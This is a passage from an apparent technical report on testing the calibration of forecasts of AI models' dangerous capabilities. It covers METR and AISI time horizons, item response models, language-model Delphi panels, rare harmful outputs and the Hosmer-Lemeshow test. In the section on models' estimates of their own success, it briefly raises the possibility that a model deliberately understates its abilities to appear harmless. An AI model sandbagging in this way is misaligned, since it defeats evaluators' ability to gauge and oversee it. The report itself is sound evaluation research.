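Small errors around a decision threshold can also do great harm. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that translates easily to AI evaluations. Suppose a model succeeds on 75 of 100 tasks, and a forecaster had predicted a 0.74 probability of success for each of those 75 and 0.76 for each of the 25 it failed. Changing every prediction by 0.01 would give a perfectly calibrated constant forecast of 0.75. But an evaluator who takes precautions whenever the prediction is at least 0.75 would take them only for the 25 tasks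 the model failed.

These predictions would pass a Hosmer-Lemeshow test with fixed cutpoints at 0.7 and 0.8, because all 100 tasks fall into one group with 74.5 expected successes and 75 observed. Equal-sized groups or a cutpoint at 0.75 would expose the error.

Rossellini and colleagues argue that a useful measure of calibration must be possible to estimate from data, and that a small value must limit the loss from acting on the predictions. The common *expected calibration error*, the average gap between each prediction and the true success rate among cases with that prediction, limits the loss but cannot be estimated reliably when predictions vary continuously. Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure based on the largest total error over any interval of the probability scale. If this measure is small, no rule that acts only above some cutoff can do much better than acting on the predictions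 as they stand. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to rules of any form, if decision makers respond to the predictions in a prescribed way.

None of these measures certifies that each prediction is right for its own task. Valentin notes that no finite sample can test this in general. An evaluator could certify individual predictions by repeating each task, but showing that a single prediction near 0.5 is within 10 percentage points of the true probability would take about 214 independent attempts, or about 10,700 for a suite of 50 such tasks.

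Evaluators can sometimes tell that a predicted probability is wrong without running any attack attempts. If completing an attack requires completing its final step, the attack cannot be more likely to succeed than that step. Matta and colleagues ran a similar check on a language model's confidence in its own answers to two-step questions. In 31% of cases, the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step with the first answer supplied. At least one of the two probabilities must then be wrong, and a calibration test might not detect the error.

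### What a rejection is worth

*Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers can discount the test's more informative result. The researchers built a logistic model that uses eight blood measurements to predict kidney injury in patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They stated that a p-value above 0.05 indicates good calibration. The p-value was 0.1056 for the 1,102 patients used to fit the model, but 0.0024 for 471 other patients.

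They still judged the model adequately calibrated for sorting patients by risk. They attributed the rejection to the test's sensitivity to sample size and the number of groups, and noted that the calibration curve looked acceptable. They also found that acting on the model's predictions was better than treating everyone or no one, but this can also be true of a miscalibrated model.

Sample size is a weak explanation for the failure, since the model passed with 1,102 patients and failed with 471. The number of groups might matter, and repeating the test with different numbers of groups would have helped to check this. The p-value also gives a rough estimate of the error. If the test used ten groups and ten degrees of freedom, C was about 27, which is 17 more than the average for calibrated predictions. This gives ε = √(17/471) = 0.19. For a patient with a risk of 0.35, close to the study's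 average, the error is about 9 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 13. An error this large could change some treatment decisions.

The rejection deserved more weight than the earlier pass because it came from new patients. If an evaluator fixes the groups in advance and the outcomes are independent, the test rejects calibrated predictions only about 5% of the time, so a rejection is good evidence of an error. The gaps between predicted and observed rates in each group can then show whether the forecaster underestimated the danger and by how much. The test is a reasonable first screen because it takes almost no work once the outcomes are available, but after a pass the evaluator still has to find out how large an error the data can't rule out.

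## Existing predictions of dangerous capabilities and their accuracy

Several groups publish probabilities that AI models will succeed at dangerous-capability evaluations or closely related tasks. Most come from logistic models fitted to earlier results, but some come from language models that estimate them directly. The groups checked their predictions in very different ways, and only some checks used tasks or models that the forecaster had not seen.

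### Success against human task time

The best-known predictions come from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help. Its suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take skilled humans from one second to more than 20 hours, and are grouped into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

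METR fits a separate logistic model for each AI model, with the logarithm of the human time t as its only input:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are 1 and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% probability means odds of 4, so the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

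In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% time horizon in METR's results, about 12 hours. Its 80% time horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of 0.59. For a four-hour task, the predicted odds of success are 3^0.59, or about 1.9, which is a probability of 0.66.

METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families. To estimate uncertainty, it repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve. The resulting interval often runs from half the estimated horizon to double it. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. When it left out the 34 public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to about 7 hours, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of research-engineering tasks.

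A prediction of 50% is also an average over tasks that differ greatly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest, so a prediction of 50% is badly wrong for most of them.

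### Failures on easy tasks

METR reported in March 2026 that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and that these failures distort the whole fitted logistic curve. If the curve gives a set of easy tasks a 99.9% probability of success but 10 of 100 attempts fail, the log-likelihood of those results is about −69. It would be about −33 if the curve gave the same tasks a 90% probability. Fitting favors the higher log-likelihood, so it flattens the curve, which also raises the predicted probability of success on very long tasks.

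METR showed that better results can lower a model's estimated 50% time horizon. When it changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR then tried about a dozen other ways to fit the data. One version capped the probability of success at 99.5%, and another allowed repeated attempts at a task to share a success rate. Others used curves with thicker tails or no fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most results stayed within the original confidence intervals, which were very wide.

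METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time, refitting the curve for an AI model and predicting that model's results on the omitted family. It scored the predictions by squared error and log-likelihood. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best on both measures, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise.

The shared slope reduces Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 8.4 hours, but many of the predicted probabilities change much less. The probabilities below follow from each method's two time horizons.

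| Human task time | Separate slope | Shared slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 42% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

The two curves almost agree on four-hour tasks. They differ most on day-long tasks, where METR has little data. On one-minute tasks, their predicted failure rates differ by a factor of four. A calibration check would therefore have to look closely at the shortest and longest tasks.

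The family-by-family comparison tests these curves on held-out tasks and is the strongest published check of them. It ranks the methods, but it doesn't show whether models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks with a predicted probability of 80%. It also doesn't test the curves on held-out AI models, because METR had each model's results on all the other task families when it made the predictions.

The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts by humans fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. When nobody has timed the task and a researcher estimates its length, the factor is about 4. A rough correction for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a further 25% to 40% under the usual logistic model, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. The noise may distort the predicted probabilities less than the horizon,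 because a curve fitted to noisy times can still give the right average success rate for new tasks whose times are equally noisy. It will be wrong for tasks with more accurate times.

METR warned in May 2026 that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026 it reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The older checks do not cover those tasks or the newest models.

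### Cyber time horizons

AISI applies the same idea to its suite of short cyber tasks and usually reports the 80% horizon. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

This suite is now too easy for the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with AISI's token limit. If there are no failures to show where success begins to fall, a logistic curve's predictions for longer tasks depend almost entirely on its assumed shape. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons.

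Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model changed this estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model drives the trend. This check does not show that a task with a predicted success probability of 80% has an 80% chance of success, and AISI reports no test of the probabilities on held-out tasks.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to 291 offensive cyber tasks with help from ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. If its probability of success falls with task length about as steeply as METR found for Opus 4.6, the larger budget raises that probability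 on a 3.1-hour task from 50% to about 70%. The Decoder mentions no comparison of predicted and observed success on new tasks.

### Item response models

The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty, so some researchers estimate difficulty from the AI results instead. They use item response models, which come from educational testing and assign an ability to each test-taker and a difficulty to each question. The simplest, the Rasch model, is the ability-minus-difficulty formula that Krsteski and Meyer use.

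*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 11 AI agents on 250 tasks. Each agent made four attempts per task to find and repair security flaws in real software without being told what or where they were. These tasks are defensive, but finding unknown flaws is also useful to an attacker. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted probability of success was 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. On 66 of the tasks, even the strongest agent's predicted probability was below 50%.

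These predictions have not been checked on held-out data. The benchmark calls 150 of its tasks "held-out" because their contents are private, so that new AI models cannot train on them, but the Rasch fit includes all 250 tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also give no calibration figure.

Their other results suggest that the Rasch model's single ability score misses some differences between agents. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra on 64%, so their estimated abilities are close, and a Rasch model would predict mixed results on a similar number of tasks for each. But Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks and Astra on only 44, because Astra more often succeeded on all four attempts or failed all four. Opus 5.5 also solved 33 tasks at least once that Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never solved.

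A basic Rasch model cannot predict success on a task that nobody has attempted, because it has no difficulty estimate for that task. *Agent psychometrics* estimates the difficulty of such coding tasks from the task's description, its tests and a reference solution. It also splits an agent's ability into one part for the language model and another for the scaffold, the software through which the model acts. The study has the most varied held-out checks of any work described here.

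| What was held out | AUC of simple baseline | AUC of item response model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, on four benchmarks | 0.66 to 0.73 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Combinations of model and scaffold, on two benchmarks | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| Whole benchmarks, two cases | 0.57 to 0.64 | 0.70 to 0.74 |

The researchers had already seen the language model and the scaffold in each held-out combination separately, so this is not a test on entirely new AI models. More importantly, the study reports only AUC, with no calibration figures.

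The paper also reports that, before a new combination attempted any tasks, the average error in its predicted ability was 0.79 on the log-odds scale. For a task where the combination's true chance of success was 50%, an error of that size would give a prediction of 31% or 69%.

Errors in predicted difficulty also make the predicted probabilities too extreme, which AUC can hide. Suppose the formula gives a task log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88%, but the predicted difficulties typically miss by 2 units in either direction. If a task is easier than predicted, the chance of success can rise by at most 12 points, but if it is harder, the chance can fall by far more. On average, about 78% of the attempts will succeed, even though the difficulty estimates are right on average.

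Krsteski and Meyer found that difficulty is hard to predict across a wider range of benchmarks, including the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The rank correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty (where 1 is a perfect ranking) was 0.40 when similar tasks were available for fitting, and 0.23 on benchmarks left out entirely. They also point out that a task may be unexpectedly hard because its description or tests are faulty, in which case a large gap between prediction and outcome is partly due to flaws in the evaluation.

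### Panels of language models

In the Delphi method, several experts give estimates, see an anonymous summary of the answers, and then revise their estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the human experts with language models that each played a different role, such as a malware analyst or a threat-intelligence specialist. The aim is to estimate risk-model quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the probability that an attacker with AI help develops working malware.

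Because the true values of those quantities are unknown, Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on success rates from three cyber benchmarks. They hid one agent's result, gave the panel the other agents' results with descriptions, and asked it to estimate the missing rate. On BountyBench, which has three types of task, they hid one agent's rate on one type at a time. Each prediction was the average of five estimates from a single round, so this check did not test the discussion and revision that define the Delphi method.

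The table gives errors in percentage points for panels that used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The calibration error is the expected calibration error, computed with ten equal-width bins.

| Benchmark | Tasks behind each rate | Average error of each rate (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Calibration error (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 40 | 5.7, 6.1 | 1.6, 2.8 |
| Cybench | 40 | 4.5, 4.9 | 4.1, 3.0 |
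| CyberGym | 1,507 | 5.6, 4.9 | 2.6, 2.2 |

These are good results, since predicting the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. GPT-5.1's average error on Cybench rose from 4.5 to 18.9 points when it had to state the rates from memory, so the panels were not just recalling published scores.

The calibration errors are smaller than the average errors partly because overestimates and underestimates cancel within a bin. With 40 tasks, chance can easily move an observed rate by 5 points, so the average errors on BountyBench and Cybench may be mostly noise. With CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the standard deviation of the observed rate due to chance is at most 1.3 points, so the panels' errors of about 5 points are mostly real, and the calibration error understates them by about half.

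Lorenz and Fritz also estimated how much calibration error chance alone would produce. They simulated 10,000 sets of results in which each task succeeded with its predicted probability, and recalculated the error each time. On BountyBench and Cybench, the observed errors were within the range that chance would produce. On CyberGym, chance would rarely produce an error above 0.6 points, and all five language models they tested had errors between 2.1 and 4.5 points. The results on BountyBench and Cybench are little evidence of calibration, because those benchmarks are too small to detect errors of the size found on CyberGym.

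Predicting a hidden agent's results is easier than predicting those of a new generation of AI models, because the panel usually saw both weaker and stronger agents and could place the missing one between them. On CyberGym, the largest gap was in the highest bin, where the hidden agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen. An evaluator who wants a warning about the next AI model will often face this situation.

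The predictions also concern an agent's success rate over a whole set of tasks, so they do not help an evaluator decide which tasks to run. Lorenz and Fritz found good agreement with human experts on many of the quantities that cannot be measured. Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than agreement with outcomes, because experts can be wrong. In one malware study, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 points.

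### Rare harmful outputs

A model may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then answer it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a small number of test queries. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would produce a harmful output, even when that probability was far too small to show up in ordinary testing. They used these measurements to predict the highest probability among a much larger number of queries.

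Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, ln(−ln Q(n)) falls linearly as ln n grows, and they fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8. If the line holds, −ln Q falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n, so one query in 100,000 will have a probability above about 0.0004.

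The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 separate queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Even if the best 72% of forecasts had all missed by a full factor of ten, the rest would have to miss by about 3.5 orders of magnitude on average to produce that figure. Most forecasts were therefore useful as rough warnings, but a minority were wrong by factors of thousands.

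The held-out queries came from the same source as the test queries and went to the same AI model. Real users may ask different questions. Most of the measurements used the probability of a particular harmful text or keyword as a stand-in for the probability of useful instructions. Jones and colleagues compared each forecast with a measured probability instead of a success or failure, so their errors are not directly comparable with the calibration errors above.

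### Models' estimates of their own success

An evaluator could also ask the AI model how likely it is to succeed at a task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) did this with three open-weight models and two sets of tasks that require typing commands into a computer terminal. Each model saw only the task description and gave a probability before taking any action. The paper then compared that probability with the model's results over 32 attempts. The tasks test general computer skills, not dangerous capabilities.

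All three models were overconfident on both sets. These are the results for the easier set of 100 tasks.

| Model | Average prediction | Actual success rate | Overestimate in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 |

The models' predictions differ far less than their results. On one task from the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

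Suvarna and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. It was 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and between 0.30 and 0.40 for the two small models. Predicting 50% for every task would score no worse than 0.25, which is better than either small model did. Even GLM-5.2 would have scored slightly better by predicting its overall success rate, 73%, for every task, although that rate was not available in advance.

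These estimates came before the attempts, so they are predictions. Their errors overstate the danger, which is the safer direction for an evaluator. However, a model could deliberately give low estimates to appear harmless, and this experiment did not test for that.

### Use of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test

No published work appears to use the Hosmer-Lemeshow test on predictions of dangerous capabilities, and none of the checks described above uses it. The closest check is Lorenz and Fritz's simulation, which also compares predicted and observed success within bins. It averages the absolute gaps instead of adding squared ones, and it finds the p-value by simulation instead of from a chi-square distribution.

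Missing data cannot be the main reason. METR and Lyptus Research publish their results, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have released 4,400 attempts from their public tasks.

Published figures are sometimes enough to work out the test's result. With fixed bins, each group adds to C at least four times its number of outcomes multiplied by its squared gap, because p̄(1 − p̄) is never more than 1/4. C is therefore at least 4N × ECE², where N is the total number of outcomes and ECE is the calibration error. CyberGym has 23 agents and 1,507 tasks, which gives 34,661 outcomes. Even the smallest calibration error there, 2.1 points, puts C at 61 or more, while the cutoff for ten groups is 18.3. If the outcomes were independent, the test would reject the predictions of all five language models. Yet an average gap of 2 to 4 points would change few decisions about which evaluations to run.

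The models' estimates of their own success have the opposite problem. With one attempt at each of the 100 tasks and the average results in the table, C would be at least 90 for Qwen3.5-9B and 27 for Tmax-9B, so the ten-group test would reject both sets of predictions however the tasks were grouped. For GLM-5.2, C would be at least 14, which is not enough to guarantee rejection. The test could therefore pass predictions that were 13 points too high on average, even though a test of the total number of successes would reject them.

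## What evaluation data do to the test

The CyberGym calculation assumed 34,661 independent outcomes, but 23 agents attempted the same 1,507 tasks, so one task that is harder than it looks can produce 23 unexpected failures. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test also needs enough expected successes and failures in each group, and its result is useful for planning only if future outcomes resemble the tested ones. AI evaluations often break these conditions, and the test then rejects calibrated predictions or passes bad ones, depending on which condition fails.

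### Repeated attempts at the same task

METR usually runs eight attempts at each task. Suppose a forecaster gives every task in a set a probability of 0.5, and the model always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Attempts after the first then provide no new information.

Let ρ be the correlation between two attempts at the same task, among tasks with the same prediction p. It is 0 if those tasks all have the same chance of success, and 1 if the model always solves or always fails each one. The number of successes in m attempts at a task has variance

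m p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With eight attempts and ρ = 0.5, the factor in brackets is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. The Hosmer-Lemeshow formula leaves this factor out, so each squared gap is 4.5 times too large on average. With ten groups and new outcomes, C averages about 45 instead of 10, above the cutoff of 18.3.

The table gives approximate results for calibrated predictions on 100 tasks with eight attempts each, in ten groups of ten tasks.

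| Correlation between attempts | Factor in the variance | Average of C | Share of calibrated predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 17 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 31 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 45 | 94% |

A proof by Ebrahim and colleagues helps to explain these false alarms. Squaring a group's gap produces a term for every pair of outcomes in the group, (yᵢ − p̄)(yⱼ − p̄), which is positive when both outcomes miss the prediction in the same direction. Two outcomes tend to miss in the same direction if the prediction is too low for both, or if they are attempts at the same task. Ebrahim and colleagues removed the terms for single outcomes and showed that the rest is the most powerful large-sample test for a small correlation within groups. C therefore cannot distinguish dependence from miscalibration. For example, 800 independent attempts would also give an average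 of 45 if every prediction near 0.5 were wrong by about 10 percentage points.

The size of the correlation is uncertain. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which ran most agents 64 times on each question, reports a correlation between attempts of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. These figures include differences in difficulty that a good forecaster would predict, so the correlation between attempts should be lower among tasks with the same prediction. METR assumed 0.1 in one of its alternative fits.

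ρ may be higher for forecasts based only on human task time. GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If its chance of success was one half on each task it sometimes solved, ρ is about 0.67 across the whole group. The problem may also grow as models improve. On GAIA's hardest level, Mustahsan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5.

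These rejections are false alarms for an evaluator who wants to use the same forecasting method on the next suite. If the model always solves seven tasks in a group of ten and never solves the other three, a prediction of 0.5 is too low for that group. But the forecaster only claimed that the model can solve half of all tasks of this kind, and if that were true, a group of ten would include seven or more solvable tasks 17% of the time.

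Dependence also makes errors harder to detect, because correlated attempts contain less information than independent ones. An analyst who knew that ρ was 0.5 could divide C by 4.5 and bring the false-alarm rate back to about 5%. But the 800 attempts would contain about as much information as 178 independent ones (800/4.5). The corrected test would detect a 10-point error in predictions near 0.5 about 38% of the time, compared with 99% for 800 independent attempts.

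If the analyst keeps only one attempt per task, they don't need to know ρ, but the power falls further, to 21%. The loss is greater when the correlation is low. At ρ = 0.1, the 800 attempts are equivalent to about 471 independent ones, but the analyst would keep only 100.

It is better to spend the attempts on more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of an average success rate as

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

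where n is the number of tasks, T the number of attempts at each, σ_b² the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between attempts at one task. If the total nT is fixed, only the first term changes, and it shrinks as n grows. One attempt at each of 800 unrelated tasks would be worth the full 800. However, someone has to build those tasks, and this can cost far more than running the model again.

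Surjanovic and Loughin found the opposite problem, too few rejections, when they fitted large models to repeated attempts and tested those models on the same data. In their simulations, attempts with the same inputs were independent, so no unexplained differences between tasks remained. Real evaluation data can have both problems, and an analyst can't tell from C alone which is stronger.

### Task families

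Similar tasks cause the same problem even if the model attempts each one only once. A model that can exploit one kind of flaw will probably solve several tasks built around that flaw. The variance formula still applies, with the number of similar tasks in place of the number of attempts. For 16 similar tasks with the same prediction and a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, the factor is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4.

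With one attempt at each of METR's roughly 230 tasks, each decile group would hold about 23 tasks, so a family of 20 tasks with similar lengths could nearly fill one group. In the extreme case where those 20 tasks always succeed or fail together, that group alone would add 17.5 to C on average, instead of the 1 it would add if outcomes were independent.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust the uncertainty of an average score for the observed similarity of scores within a family. A family counts as one observation if its scores are perfectly correlated, and each task counts separately if they are uncorrelated. Similarly, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, resamples whole families or whole sets of repeated attempts. The ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow formula has no such adjustment.

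Leaving out the adjustment can also badly distort the results of other analyses. In simulations for *Consequences of ignoring clustering in linear regression*, ordinary regression produced a false association about 70% of the time when the within-cluster correlation was 0.30 and the input was continuous. But adjusting for clusters is hard in a small suite. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found no readily available conventional method for calculating confidence intervals from small sets of clustered questions.

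An evaluator could instead keep one task from each family. This would leave about 80 outcomes from METR's suite, and with so few, the ten-group test would detect a 10-percentage-point error in predictions near 0.5 only about 17% of the time.

### Predictions near 0 and 1

For the most dangerous tasks, a forecaster may predict a success rate of 1% or less. Suppose the forecaster predicts 0.01 for each of 50 independent tasks and the model fails them all. The group has 0.5 expected successes and adds 0.5²/0.495, or about 0.5, to C. The data are consistent with a true success rate of up to 5.8%, nearly six times the prediction, even though such a small contribution to C looks like good agreement. The 5.8% figure is the one-sided 95% upper bound, which solves (1 − r)⁵⁰ = 0.05.

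A single success would also add 0.5, because one is as far from the expected 0.5 as zero is. Two successes would add 4.5, still well below the ten-group cutoff of 18.3. If the true rate were 5%, the model would have two successes or fewer 54% of the time. The test can therefore easily miss a fivefold underestimate of the success rate.

Small groups cause false alarms. If a group has only five tasks, each with a predicted success probability of 0.01, the expected number of successes is 0.05, and one success adds 0.95²/0.0495, or 18.2, to the test statistic. The test then rejects the predictions if the other nine groups add just 0.1 in total. Even if the predictions are correct, the small group will have at least one success 4.9% of the time.

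If all 50 tasks have a prediction of 0.01 and the analyst splits them at random into ten groups of five, the test rejects the predictions whenever there is any success. It therefore rejects 39% of the time when the predictions are exactly right. With one success among the 50 tasks, C is 18.7 with ten groups and 0.5 with one group.

Ebrahim and colleagues recommend using fewer groups when any group has less than about 0.5 expected successes or 0.5 expected failures. They simulated outcomes for 1,000 burn patients, many of whom had a risk of death near zero, and the ordinary test rejected correct predictions 8% to 10% of the time. They say their corrected version needs about one expected success and one expected failure in each group. This is more lenient than the usual minimum of five, but a group with predictions of 0.01 still needs 100 tasks to meet it.

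Predictions near 1 need just as much data. METR estimates that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. That is close to the 299 independent tasks a model must complete without a failure before the upper bound on its failure rate falls below 1%.

METR adds that the share of broken or wrongly graded tasks must be far below 1%. Suppose 100 tasks each have a predicted success probability of 0.999, and a bug makes two of them impossible. Those two failures add 36 to the test statistic C, so the test rejects predictions that may be right for every working task.

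### Tied predictions

Evaluation data contain many ties besides those between repeated attempts, because different tasks can have the same difficulty score. METR's researchers are likely to estimate task lengths in round numbers, such as four hours. In a Rasch model, if every agent makes the same number of attempts at every task, a task's total number of successes determines its difficulty. The 11 agents in the CWE-bench study each made four attempts at every task, so a task's total lies between 0 and 44, and the 250 tasks can have at most 45 different difficulties.

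The grouping of tied tasks matters more when each task is attempted repeatedly. Suppose each group holds ten tasks with eight attempts each, all with a predicted probability of 0.5. A task that the model always solves has four more successes than expected. Swapping it with a task in a neighbouring group that has four successes changes the gap between observed and expected successes by 4 in both groups. If the gaps were zero before, each group now adds 16/20 = 0.8 to C. If they were 4 and −4, the same swap could remove them or double them.

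Ties can cause either false alarms or missed errors. If the analyst keeps tied tasks together, a suite with few distinct difficulties may have fewer than ten usable groups.

### Failures on easy tasks

METR found failures on very easy tasks, which suggest an error in the tail of the logistic curve. If a curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success on new tasks and the true chance is 90%, the test should detect the error. With 23 such tasks in a group, the model would have a 91% chance of failing at least one, and a single failure would add more than 40 to C.

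But this situation rarely remains after fitting, because fitting flattens the curve. METR's separate-slope curve for Opus 4.6 gives a one-minute task a 98.0% chance of success, and its shared-slope curve gives 99.5%. If the true chance is 99.5% and the forecaster predicts 98%, a group of 23 tasks has no failures 89% of the time and adds about 0.5 to C. If the true chance is 98% and the forecaster predicts 99.5%, the group has no failures 63% of the time, and one failure adds only 6.9.

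At 12 hours, the same two curves give probabilities of 50% and 42%. If one is right, the other is off by 8 percentage points, which adds only about 0.6 to the average of C for a group of 23 tasks. The test would probably miss the error at both ends of the curve, much as it usually missed the wrong link function in the simulations by Hosmer and colleagues.

### New models

Evaluators want predictions about AI models that don't exist yet, but they can only test predictions about models that do. A forecaster may have to assume how fast AI ability grows, and past data often fit more than one assumption.

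Four growth curves fit METR's results for models released up to December 2025 about equally well, each with a Brier score of 0.067 and nearly identical calibration. In the first, ability rises in a straight line over time. The second is quadratic, the third follows a power law, and the fourth levels off. When extended into the future, the first three all eventually reach a 50% time horizon of one month, but the fourth almost never does.

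The Hosmer-Lemeshow test would help little in choosing among these curves, because they predict past models' results equally well. A pass would also be little evidence that forecasts for a new model are accurate, because the fitting estimated each past model's ability partly from that model's own results. For a model that has not attempted any tasks, a forecaster would have only the growth curve.

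Suppose one curve predicts a 50% time horizon of 10 hours for the next model and another predicts 20 hours. If the model's success rate falls with task length as steeply as METR found for Opus 4.6, the predicted probabilities of success on a 10-hour task are 50% and 60%. The same past results would support both forecasts, but at least one would be wrong.

Trends have already changed faster than forecasters expected. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. It later shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024. A forecaster whose predictions were calibrated on earlier models could have missed these changes.

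Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. According to METR, time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Assuming the same slope as for Opus 4.6, a task with an 80% chance of success on the software curve would have a 21% to 31% chance if it required this skill.

If the forecaster overestimates a new model's ability, the predictions for all its tasks tend to be too high. Hundreds of attempts by that model can show that the predictions were wrong for it, but they are only one example of how well the method predicts a new model's ability. An evaluator needs outcomes from many new models to learn whether the method usually works.

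### Token budgets, prompts and hidden capability

AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that results are comparable over time, but it says that results obtained with this limit and its simple agent software understate what models can do. It has used up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges and expects performance to keep improving beyond that. Recent models gain the most from higher token limits, so a correction based on older models may be too small.

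The wording of a prompt can also matter. Matta and colleagues asked a language model the same factual questions in two wordings, with 16 answers to each. The share of answers that agreed with one another differed by 0.163 on average between wordings. This is weak evidence of an effect, because with so few samples, chance alone would produce an average difference of around 0.14 if about half the answers agree.

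Companies can also change a model without giving it a new name. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which solved a cyber range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that range before. A prediction based on the earlier version's failures would have been too low.

A model that fails with one budget, set of tools or prompt may succeed with another, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability. Suppose a forecaster predicts that an attacker with a large budget has a 70% chance of success, but the evaluator runs the model with a small budget and sees it succeed in 50% of attempts. With enough attempts, the test will reject the forecast, even if 70% is right for the attacker. In that case, a forecast of 50% will pass even though it underestimates the danger. The test result is meaningful only if the evaluation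 uses the budget, tools and prompts that the forecast is about.

### Threshold predictions

Splitting a dozen predictions of whether a model will cross a danger threshold into ten groups leaves only one or two results in each. The test then has the same problem as the Pearson test with unique patients, because a group with one result and a predicted probability of 0.5 adds 1 to C whether or not the model crosses the threshold.

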